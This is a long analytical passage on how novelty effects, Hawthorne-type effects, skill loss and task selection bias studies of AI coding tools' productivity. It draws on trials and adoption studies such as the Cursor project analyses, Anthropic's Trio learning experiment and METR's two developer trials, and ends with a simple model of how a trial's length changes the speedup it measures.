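Enthusiasm most directly leads new users to try the tool on more tasks, which saves time where it works well and wastes time where it doesn't. Some of this extra use stops because people learn where the tool fails, which is ordinary learning. The part due to novelty stops because they lose interest, even if the tool was helping.

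New users may also work longer. Extra hours make the tool look more productive in a study that counts output per month, but not in a trial that records hours per task, because the trial logs the added time. Scientific American describes research from the Haas School of Business at Berkeley in which employees at one US technology company took on more tasks and worked faster, although AI was supposed to lighten their load. Such extra effort may persist after the enthusiasm fades, because employers may come to expect it.

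People also tend to start projects that suit a new tool. A prototype grows quickly in its first weeks and then needs slower work, such as fixing rare errors. Becker and colleagues limited this problem by having developers define their tasks before learning whether they could use AI. Studies that follow people or projects after adoption lack this safeguard.

Finally, enthusiasts tolerate failure more readily, and may rewrite a request five times when a bored user would give up after one attempt and write the code by hand. The extra attempts make tasks take longer, although enthusiasm may also make users perceive a larger speedup. Novelty can therefore lower the measured speedup in a timed trial, whereas in studies of monthly output it mostly exaggerates the benefit.

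### The Hawthorne data

The Hawthorne effect is named after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, where engineers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927 and recorded workers' output. According to the usual account, output rose after every change, even when the light got worse. Most experts believed that the data no longer existed, but Levitt and List (2009) found them in two archives and analysed them in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*

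The usual account of the Hawthorne lighting experiments turned out to be wrong. Output jumped on days when the lighting changed, but those were always Mondays, and it jumped just as much on other Mondays. In the first year, output in all three workrooms rose to about 10% above its starting level, then fell when the experiments paused for the summer. It fell again the next summer, even in two rooms that had already left the experiment, which suggests a seasonal pattern rather than a Hawthorne effect.

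One comparison favoured a Hawthorne effect. Output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them, after adjustment for long-term trends, weather and light levels. The difference disappeared when Levitt and List compared only days in the same room, month and year. They left the question open because this stricter comparison would detect a sudden change when experiments started or stopped but could miss a gradual one. Workers also responded slightly more to changes in the lamps, which the experimenters controlled, than to changes in daylight, but a typical change in the lamps altered output by less than 1%.

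These data give little reason to expect a large effect from being watched in an AI trial. They also show that a seasonal dip is easily mistaken for fading enthusiasm, so studies of novelty need a comparison group measured over the same months.

### Computers in the classroom

Schools provided some of the earliest evidence that gains from computers shrink with time. Kulik, Bangert and Williams (1983) pooled 51 studies of computer-based teaching in secondary schools. Pupils taught with computers scored an average of 0.32 standard deviations higher in final exams than conventionally taught pupils. The advantage was 0.56 in studies of up to four weeks, 0.30 in studies of five to eight weeks, and 0.20 in longer ones.

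Clark (1983), in *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media*, attributed this decline to novelty, arguing that pupils put more effort into a new medium and ease off as it becomes familiar. If that explains the whole decline, a four-week study would overstate the lasting effect almost threefold.

But the comparison is between different studies, not between the same pupils at week 2 and week 10. A short study may teach one narrow topic and test only that topic, which would produce a larger gain without any novelty. Clark also noted that the advantage of new media more or less disappeared when the same instructor prepared both versions of a course, so some of the gain may have come from better lessons. The results fit a novelty effect but don't measure its size, and school exams measure something very different from research productivity.

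### Projects that adopted Cursor

A more recent study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), followed 806 open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers found these projects by searching GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for configuration files that tell Cursor's AI how to behave. They took the first appearance of such a file as the date of adoption.

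For comparison, they selected 1,380 projects that never visibly adopted it. They matched on programming language and on each project's history, especially its activity over the previous six months, so a growing project would usually be compared with another growing one. They then estimated what each adopting project would have produced without Cursor:

predicted log output = project's usual level + effect of the calendar month + adjustments for size, age and activity.

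They fitted this equation only to months without Cursor, meaning the months before adoption and all months of the comparison projects. The effect h months after adoption is the average gap between actual and predicted output at that point. This gap reflects Cursor's effect only if adopting projects would otherwise have developed like the comparison projects.

In the first month after adoption, projects made 55% more commits (saved sets of changes) than predicted and added three to five times as many lines of code. In the second month, the increase in commits fell to about 15%. After that, neither measure showed a significant gain. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added were 29% above the prediction and commits were 3% above it, which is indistinguishable from zero.

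Code complexity, by contrast, was 42% higher on average after adoption and stayed high. The complexity score rises with features that make code harder to understand, such as deeply nested conditions. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and also stayed high.

The result for speed is more reliable than the result for quality. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods, and all three showed the early burst and the decline. For complexity, one of the alternative methods gave a 26% rise and the other a 4% fall that could easily be chance. Counting lines added tends to overstate progress. In the two years of editor logs behind *Evolving with AI*, AI users also deleted significantly more code than non-users.

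### Fading enthusiasm or growing complexity

The decline may have happened because developers lost their enthusiasm and used Cursor less, or because the extra complexity made their code slower to work on. The second explanation would not be a novelty effect, because the delay would remain however familiar the tool became.

He and colleagues also estimated how complexity in one month affects output in the next, which makes it possible to check how much of the decline complexity could explain. On a logarithmic scale, Cursor's effect on lines added was 1.04 with complexity held constant, or about 2.8 times as many lines. A 1% rise in complexity reduced the next month's lines by about 0.72%. The observed 42% rise is 0.35 on the logarithmic scale, so it would cost

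0.72 × 0.35 ≈ 0.25,

or about a quarter of the 1.04. Complexity would have had to rise more than fourfold to cancel the whole gain. The same calculation for the 30% rise in warnings gives about 15% of the gain. Even adding the two together, which probably counts some of the same problems twice, leaves more than half of the decline unexplained.

To explain why the speed gain faded, He et al. suggest a cycle of excitement, frustration and abandonment, in which developers first try Cursor on work it does well, such as quick prototypes, then meet harder problems and use it less or stop. The gain did continue in months when someone was still editing the Cursor configuration files. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because editing those files is itself project activity, so those months would tend to be busy anyway. The gain still faded in projects where the people who edited the files made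 at least 80% of the commits. He et al. did not observe how much anyone used Cursor.

Part of the burst may also come from how the study dated adoption. A project can add a configuration file only in a month when somebody is working on it, and developers may set up a new editor just as they begin a large piece of work. Output would then be high in the adoption month and fall afterwards even if Cursor had no effect. The pattern was weaker but still present when He and colleagues analyzed only months with at least one commit.

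Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used nearly the same method to study projects that adopted coding agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. They separated projects with no visible sign of earlier AI editor use from those that had already used one.

| | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Projects adopting agents | 401 | 117 |
| Average change in commits | +36% | +3% |
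| Average change in lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Lines added in later months | +49% to +109% | about −61% by month six |
| Average change in complexity | +35% | +43% |

Complexity rose by similar amounts in both groups, but output stayed steady in one and fell sharply in the other. This is further evidence that complexity alone does not cause the decline, unless it does more damage in the second group. It might, because those projects were more popular and had more proposed changes to review.

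The pattern doesn't fit a simple novelty effect either. In projects without an earlier AI editor, lines added rose 216% in the first month and then stayed well above the prediction, which could be a burst of enthusiasm on top of a lasting gain. In projects that already had one, output fell below the prediction. Loss of enthusiasm could explain the end of an early gain, but a fall below the prediction requires some lasting harm or a poor comparison group. Agarwal and colleagues had only 73 comparison projects for this second group, and the group's complexity was already elevated two months before adoption.

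Fading use explains the timing of the Cursor result better than complexity does, because the gain disappeared within about two months and the burden of complexity was too small to remove it. But the study cannot show why use faded. Developers may have learned that Cursor was not helping, or they may have got bored with a helpful tool and lost a real benefit. Cursor may also have had a lasting effect for the people who kept using it, even if their project's output returned to its old level.

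### Evidence from companies

At one company, gains in developers' output grew over time instead of fading. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use did not change serving as a reference. Developers produced 1.51 times as many pull requests after three months, 1.55 times as many after six and 1.99 times as many after nine.

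A gain due only to novelty should not have kept growing for nine months. However, novelty may have contributed to the early gain, and skill and better models to the later growth. The period included the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from that of accumulated use. When they tested a fake release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The company had also set a public target, so its engineers had more reason to persist than open-source volunteers did.

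In the company's data, developers went from 14.1 to 15.2 active days a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Extra days account for at most about a third of the initial jump in output and at most a fifth of the total gain by April 2026. The share shrank because the total gain was much larger by then. On the logarithmic scale, extra days contributed at most about 0.05 of the initial 0.14 and 0.11 of the later 0.54. So there is no sign that people lost interest and went back to their old hours, though pressure to meet the target could have kept them working.

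*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted later or not at all. Coding assistants raised commits by 9%, while their effects on lines of code (12%) and pull requests (5%) were not statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed items in the firms' task trackers did not rise significantly, and for agents the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

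With so many firms, one company's target or one unusual team cannot account for the result. But these figures are averages over the time since adoption, so they provide little evidence about novelty. An average gain of 20% over a year could be a steady 20%, or 60% for four months and no gain after that. Agents are also newer than assistants, so any novelty has had less time to wear off, and more of their larger gain could be temporary.

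Chen and Stratton date adoption by firm, but a firm's engineers may start using the tool at different times over a year. Their individual bursts of enthusiasm would then overlap, and the firm's total output could rise smoothly even if each engineer's enthusiasm lasted only a month.

Changes in people's habits might show whether they are trying harder, which output counts cannot. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, examined 11 measures of the behaviour of 669 developers before and after agents came into use in their projects, and compared them with 228 developers from projects without agents. Coding effort stayed about the same and testing improved slightly. Pull request descriptions became 77% longer, but agents may have written many of them, so the increase need not reflect more human effort.

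Reviews in projects with agents became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents. Without that comparison, the change could have been mistaken for developers losing their initial care. Awan's results are therefore evidence against agents causing a general drop in effort. They do not rule out a novelty effect, because effort can rise briefly and then fall, leaving the average unchanged.

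### Plotting the effect against time since first use

Companies that run websites routinely check for novelty effects, because they test thousands of small changes on random groups of users. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes how Microsoft does this. Analysts count the days since each user first encountered a change, and plot the difference between users with and without the change against that count. A falling line suggests a novelty effect, and a rising one suggests that users are adapting to the change, which Microsoft calls primacy. Plotting against calendar dates would blur both patterns, because each date mixes people new to the change with people used to it.

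In one test, Microsoft changed a button on its news page so that it opened the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks rose by 28%, but the gain shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues think people were clicking out of confusion, because the familiar button no longer did what they expected. A decline like this can show that an effect is temporary, but it doesn't show that enthusiasm caused the effect.

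Such plots become less reliable towards the right because fewer users have many days of exposure, which makes the estimates noisier. Those users also tend to be the most loyal, which can make the line slope even if nobody's behaviour changes, just as dropout can look like learning. One solution, described in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), is to give the change to one random group early and to another later. Once both groups have it, the difference between them on any given day measures the novelty effect.

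An AI trial can use the same kind of plot by comparing AI and no-AI tasks separately for each week since participants started using the tool, but small samples make these comparisons imprecise. In the early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, the standard error for all 246 tasks was 0.079 on the log scale. For a quarter of the tasks it would be about 0.16, and for the difference between the first and last quarters about 0.22. The ratio of AI to no-AI times would have had to change by a factor of more than 1.5 between those quarters for the change to be statistically significant.

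New model releases also make it harder to tell how a tool's effects change with experience. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers, comparing each adopter with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. It found that the effects of AI tools changed over time along with major model launches. If most people in a study started in the same month, the effect of a launch six months later looks like the effect of six months' experience. A launch can also revive enthusiasm, which may matter especially for AI researchers with early access to new models. If enthusiasm lasts two months and releases come every four, they would spend half their time in a novelty period, though nobody has measured this in AI researchers.

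### How novelty and learning can hide each other

A flat line does not prove that a tool's effect has settled, because enthusiasm can fade at the same rate as skill grows. Suppose a task takes ten hours without AI and will take eight with it once the user is practised and no longer excited. At first, enthusiasm saves 1.5 hours per task, but inexperience adds 2.5.

| Week | Hours saved by enthusiasm | Hours lost to inexperience | Hours with AI | S |
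|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 | −10% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 9 | −10% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9 | −10% |
| 12 | 0 | 1.0 | 9 | −10% |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −20% |

A twelve-week trial would record a steady time saving of 10%, half the lasting saving, and its organisers might reasonably conclude that novelty and learning played no part. A trial can also overstate the lasting saving. If enthusiasm initially saved 2.5 hours and inexperience added 1.5, and both effects shrank by half an hour between the same measurements, the first four measurements would all show a saving of 30%. By week 26, the saving would fall to 20% as the remaining enthusiasm wore off.

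The early-2025 trial also found no clear trend in the slowdown over the first 50 hours of Cursor use. Practice may have made little difference, or developers may have become more skilled while losing interest.

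## Skill loss and the changing no-AI condition

A measured speedup can grow even if people get no faster with AI, because they may get slower without it. In an appendix on whether experienced Cursor users gain more from AI, Becker and colleagues warned that developers' ability to work without AI may decline as they use it more, so a speedup among heavy users could come mostly from slower work on the no-AI tasks. They had no data to test this.

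Skill loss mainly changes how long tasks take without AI, whereas inexperience and fading enthusiasm change how long they take with it. S alone does not show which time has changed. Suppose a task takes a developer ten hours with or without AI. After two years of relying on AI, the developer still needs ten hours with it but 12.5 without it. A trial would now record S = 10 ÷ 12.5 − 1 = −20%, although the developer works no faster with AI than before.

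### Why people may be slow without AI

*Lost skill* is the most obvious reason. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy, through sustained disuse, of an ability the learner once had. A programmer who has left debugging to AI for two years may have forgotten how to track down faults with a debugger. Comparing new test results with earlier ones can reveal the decline, and the remedy, in principle, is simply to start practising again.

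Failure to learn a skill is harder to detect than loss of a skill. Someone who has only ever used a programming library through an AI has no earlier score to compare against, so a before-and-after study would show no decline.

The third reason is *disruption*. Developers who have lost no skill can still work more slowly without AI because they have organised their work around it. They may have let their old editor set-up lapse, or got used to running several jobs at once. Most of this slowdown would probably disappear if they went without AI for a month. In a trial that switches conditions from task to task, they may never settle back into their old way of working.

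*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI*, a November 2026 survey of engineers, indicates which skills get less practice with AI. Respondents reported breaking problems into parts, using the debugger and reading documentation less often. They also practise new skills in directing, evaluating and correcting AI output, which *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* proposes calling "supervisory engineering work". Some of the old skills may also matter for this work, so losing them could be a problem even for people who never work without AI. The survey does not establish whether breaking down problems is one of those skills.

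### Two comparisons

A trial can compare current users of AI with two different kinds of people.

- The *withdrawal comparison* sets current users against the same users deprived of AI.
- The *intact-skill comparison* sets current users against similar people who never came to rely on AI.

Let A be the time a task takes current users with AI, D the time it takes them when deprived of it, and N the time it takes people who never relied on it. The withdrawal comparison is A/D − 1 and the intact-skill comparison is A/N − 1. The two are linked by

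A/D = (A/N) ÷ (D/N).

If reliance on AI has made people slower without it, D/N is above 1 and the tool looks better in the withdrawal comparison than in the intact-skill comparison.

| Situation | A | D | N | Withdrawal | Intact skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has lost anything | 8 | 10 | 10 | −20% | −20% |
| Reliance adds two hours without AI | 8 | 12 | 10 | −33% | −20% |
| Users also check AI output less well, which adds an hour with AI | 9 | 12 | 10 | −25% | −10% |
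| Users have learned from the AI | 8 | 9 | 10 | −11% | −20% |

The withdrawal comparison estimates how much a company would slow down if it had to switch its AI off tomorrow, perhaps because of an outage or a safety problem. This estimate should include the effects of lost skill and disruption, since the company would suffer from both. The slowdown would depend on how long the interruption lasted, because people would regain some of their old speed.

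The intact-skill comparison measures the lasting effect, which is how much AI has added to what people would otherwise have produced. It is the right comparison for estimating how far AI has accelerated research. In the second row of the table, a company that used the withdrawal comparison instead would conclude that AI makes its staff 1.5 times as fast, when the true figure is 1.25.

Trials that randomise tasks among current AI users compare working with AI with having it taken away, rather than with never having used it. This difference mattered less in early 2025, when most of Becker and colleagues' developers were new to Cursor and had years of experience working unaided on their own projects. It matters more for people who have worked with agents every day for a year. How users would perform if they had never used AI is also hard to observe, because people who still avoid AI differ from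 those who use it, and a user's own records from before AI describe older tasks.

### Anthropic's trial of learning with AI

The closest thing to an experiment on skill loss in software work studied whether AI help keeps developers from acquiring a skill in the first place. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who wrote Python at least once a week, had some experience of AI coding help and had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous code, in which a program works on one job while it waits for another. Anthropic's summary of the trial describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding.

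Each developer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and produce a full solution on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could. Afterwards all 52 developers took a 14-question quiz without AI. The quiz tested finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts, but not writing code.

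The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the no-AI group averaged 67% (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is large, at about 0.74 standard deviations. The no-AI group did better at every level of coding experience. The difference was largest on the debugging questions, and the screen recordings suggest this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

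Using AI saved little time in return. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the group without AI in about 25, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). Four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task before the cut-off, so the true difference in speed was probably somewhat larger. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

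Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six styles.

| Style of use | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
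| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the no-AI group and were slightly faster. This is weak evidence that thoughtful use of AI does no harm, because the groups had only two to seven people each and participants chose their own style. Those who asked good questions may have been the ones who would have scored well anyway.

The trial measured how much developers learned about Trio, which was new to them, in half an hour, with a quiz immediately afterwards. It does not show whether developers who already knew Trio would forget it through using AI, and quiz scores cannot be converted into hours. Nobody has followed up with these developers, but if they had to write Trio code without AI a month later, the AI group would presumably take longer, and a trial run at that point would include the extra time in its estimate of how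 much time AI saves.

One of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, with 20 people, is more relevant to the no-AI condition than their main result. The AI group was significantly faster, and 90% of it finished both tasks, compared with 60% of the group without AI. Recordings showed people without AI struggling with ordinary Python unrelated to Trio, such as how to format a string or catch an error. Shen and Tamkin added hints on this syntax for the main study, where the speedup was no longer significant. Chance may explain some of the change because the pilot was so small, but much of the pilot's speedup may have come from gaps in the no-AI group's basic knowledge, which a few lines of text could fill. It is unclear from the pilot whether those people had forgotten the syntax or had never memorized it.

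In the first of two earlier pilots, 35% of the no-AI group used AI. In the second, about 25% did, even after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

### What happens to practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in a much larger trial of ChatGPT-style help in school mathematics lessons. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. A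 third group, whose version gave hints and withheld answers, solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as pupils who had practised without AI.

The matching figure of 17 in the two trials is a coincidence. The school trial found a relative fall of 17%, while the developers' drop from 67% to 50% is 17 percentage points, or a relative fall of about a quarter. Both trials compared people who had practised with AI to people who had not, when neither group had access to it. They estimate something like D/N, the part that a speedup trial among current users cannot measure. The hint version left test scores unchanged despite the much larger gain during practice, so D/N may not always be above 1.

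People can also do worse without AI before they have had time to forget anything. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which adults recruited online solved fraction problems with or without an assistant that already had the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

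This first experiment overstated the gap because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI passed that check by copying answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people analyzed, they screened everyone beforehand. The AI group solved 71% of the later problems and the control group 77% (p = 0.02), while the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer significant. The drop was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers, but participants chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused it.

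Ten minutes is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. The AI group had less practice than the control group, and some of them probably gave up more readily once the help was removed. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, that would account for only about half of the gap in either experiment (9 of 17 points and 3 of 6). The other half must come from wrong answers, due to less practice or less care. A paid developer working on their own project has more reason to persist than an anonymous participant on a flat fee, so effects of this size from giving up are unlikely to carry over directly. But a drop in effort would lengthen D in a trial just as lost skill does, and retraining would not fix it.

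The evidence over longer periods is correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked in their practice records for a pattern associated with AI use. Users who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly, except those connected with elite contests. Among newer users who reached one such contest, which forbids AI, those who had shifted more towards the pattern tended to do better there. The proposed explanation is that contests without AI select for people who use it to add to their practice rather than to avoid it. AI companies also hire selectively, so their researchers may resemble the elite group more than the average user, but this is a guess.

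### Established skill in experienced people

The most cited evidence on the loss of existing skills comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI polyp detection, where doctors had the system for some procedures and not for others. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without AI in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

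These doctors had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months seems a very short time in which to lose the skill. The study was also not randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections:

- Patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find.
- The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.
- The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced lesions did not fall significantly, which is hard to square with a real loss of skill.

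If the fall was real, reduced attention may have caused it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* quotes the study's explanation that doctors accustomed to AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when making decisions without it.

A Norwegian trial points towards a temporary effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the hospitals took it away. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment,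 that final share was no different from the share before AI.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A habit of relying on AI could weaken unaided work in the first arrangement and disappear in the second. The results may also differ because the AI never helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Their odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which excludes a fall as large as the Polish one but not a fall of five points.

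This difference in timing matters for software trials that randomise tasks, because developers in them switch between working with and without AI, as in the Polish study. If unaided work suffers only during such alternation, developers in the no-AI condition will work more slowly than they would after a few months away from AI.

The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied skill loss over a much longer period, in a group of accountants who had used automated accounting software, without AI in the modern sense, for more than ten years. Scientific American reports that by the time they lost access to the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

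Customer support provides the best evidence in the other direction. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied support staff whose company gave them an AI that suggested replies in customer chats. The AI raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found that during outages, when staff had to work without the AI, those who had used it were still faster than they had been before they got it. They had evidently learned from it. In that case D is below N, as in the last row of the earlier table, and measuring the AI's effect by withdrawing it from current users would underestimate how much it had helped them.

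Outages have an advantage over most trials because they arrive unannounced, so people can't hold back hard cases to avoid doing them without AI. But the suggestions in this study were short replies that staff read before sending, so they learned a little from each one. Users have fewer chances to learn this way from a coding agent that changes twenty files while they do something else. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also reports lasting benefit in doctors who trained with AI and later did better on quality measures, though it assessed only six people.

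No comparable measurement exists for experienced software developers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the evidence as limited to industry data and self-reports, with causal evidence still to come. Skill loss is therefore plausible in developers, and applying the idea to AI researchers is an extrapolation from developers. The size of the effect is unknown in both groups.

### METR's second trial

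By late 2025, the no-AI condition had become a practical problem, and no one had yet been able to measure skill loss. METR began its second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The group had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

The ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the released data and put the overall speedup at 6%. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, mostly because of what the data leave out.

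Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One, whom METR invited back from the first trial, was torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much. The only hint of this in the first trial came afterwards, when one participant mentioned that they would be unlikely to join another.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that they expected to take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. If that forecast was right, each of these tasks would have shown a time saving of 90%.

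Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time to nine hours on five of them and to four hours on the other five.

| Tasks the developer submits | Average hours with AI | S |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6.5 | −35% |
| All but three of the tasks where AI helps most | 7.6 | −24% |
| Only the five where AI helps little | 9 | −10% |

Random assignment works perfectly in every row, but it applies only to the tasks that the developer submits.

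Developers also finished fewer of the no-AI tasks they had submitted, and one finished none. In the first trial, the two conditions had been balanced, with seven tasks accidentally left unfinished without AI and six with it. If people abandon the no-AI tasks that turn out to be longest, the average time without AI looks too short and the speedup too small. Any developer who did other work while waiting for an agent, but counted the whole wait as time on the task, would also have made AI look slower than it was.

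METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which makes it hard to say how far habits had changed since the first trial. Some of the missing developers might have agreed to work a day without AI at the higher rate. METR believes that developers and tasks were missing mainly because expectations of AI had risen, and that the lower pay probably contributed.

### Whether the estimate is too low

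METR's argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. They had been badly wrong about its average effect in early 2025, but were better at telling which tasks suited it. In TFD's re-analysis, the speedup was also larger on tasks where developers had forecast a large saving. So AI probably would have saved more time on the tasks they withheld than on the ones they submitted.

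It is less certain how much larger the effect is, because people may avoid working without AI for reasons other than speed. One developer compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, a comparison that is about comfort as well as time. Tasks that are tedious without AI but take about as long with it would be among the first that developers hold back, and leaving them out would not bias the estimate downwards. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of any increase since early 2025.

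METR's reasons support a lower bound on the withdrawal comparison, which measures how much these developers would gain from having AI on tasks they might otherwise do without it. They do not establish a lower bound on the intact-skill comparison, which measures the gain against how fast the developers worked without AI before any skill loss. If a year of heavy AI use had made the developers 10% slower without it, the 6% time saving that TFD estimates would mean that they took about 3% longer with AI than they had once taken without it (0.94 × 1.10 ≈ 1.03). There is no evidence that they had slowed down by that much, but the trial included no test that could have detected it.

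The missing developers make this harder to judge. METR thinks it lost the most active adopters of AI, who probably gain the most from it. They have also had the least practice working without it. Their absence therefore lowers the estimated benefit of AI and removes from the sample the group in which skill loss is most likely. The remaining developers may fairly represent people with intact skills, but their results are weak evidence of how heavy users would perform without AI.

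Habit and expectation also reinforce each other. Someone who expects AI to help uses it for more tasks, gets less practice without it, and then has more reason to expect a no-AI task to be slow and unpleasant. Each later trial would get fewer volunteers and fewer submitted tasks, even if the tool had stopped improving.

### Forbidding AI at an AI company

Working without AI is even rarer at the companies that most want to measure its effect. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae (October 2026). An engineer there who agreed to work without AI for a week would have to write code by hand, which the company has almost stopped doing.

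Such an engineer would probably be slow even if they had lost no skills. Much of the code would be AI-written, and perhaps no colleague would know it well. In the early-2025 trial, by contrast, developers had spent an average of five years on their projects and could often work from memory. Colleagues with AI would keep changing the code at their usual pace, and the engineer would have to read every change to keep up. Deadlines and project sizes would still be based on AI being available.

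A trial under these conditions could record an enormous speedup, which would be a fair estimate of what the company would lose in the first week of an outage. But it would greatly overstate how much faster research is than it would have been if AI had never arrived, because the company would then have hired, planned and written its code for people working without it. The company's usage records can't show how fast that research would have gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such data show people using existing abilities far more readily than they show new ones forming. An engineer who joined in 2026 and has always worked with Claude may have no record of unaided work.

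## What a trial of a given length estimates

Users may take weeks or months to become familiar with an AI tool. Their enthusiasm may fade faster, and their unaided skill may decline over years. The speedup a trial measures therefore depends partly on how long the trial runs. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how large this effect can be.

### The model

Let t be the number of weeks since participants started using the tool. D(t) is the natural logarithm of their speed with AI divided by their speed without it:

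D(t) = T − U·exp(−t/8) + N·exp(−t/4) + E + A·(1 − exp(−t/52)).

If D is zero, AI makes no difference to speed, and if D is positive, people are faster with it. The proportional change in time is S = exp(−D) − 1, so a D of 0.10 means people take 9.5% less time with AI.

- T is the lasting effect.
- U is the initial penalty for unfamiliarity. About 63% of it has gone after 8 weeks and 95% after 24.
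- N is the initial boost from novelty, which fades twice as fast.
- E is the expectancy effect. It covers only reactions that would end with the trial, such as discouragement at having to work without AI, and the model treats it as constant.
- A is the eventual effect of skill atrophy on unaided speed. It has a plus sign because slower work without AI makes the tool look better. It starts at zero and reaches 63% of its full size after a year.

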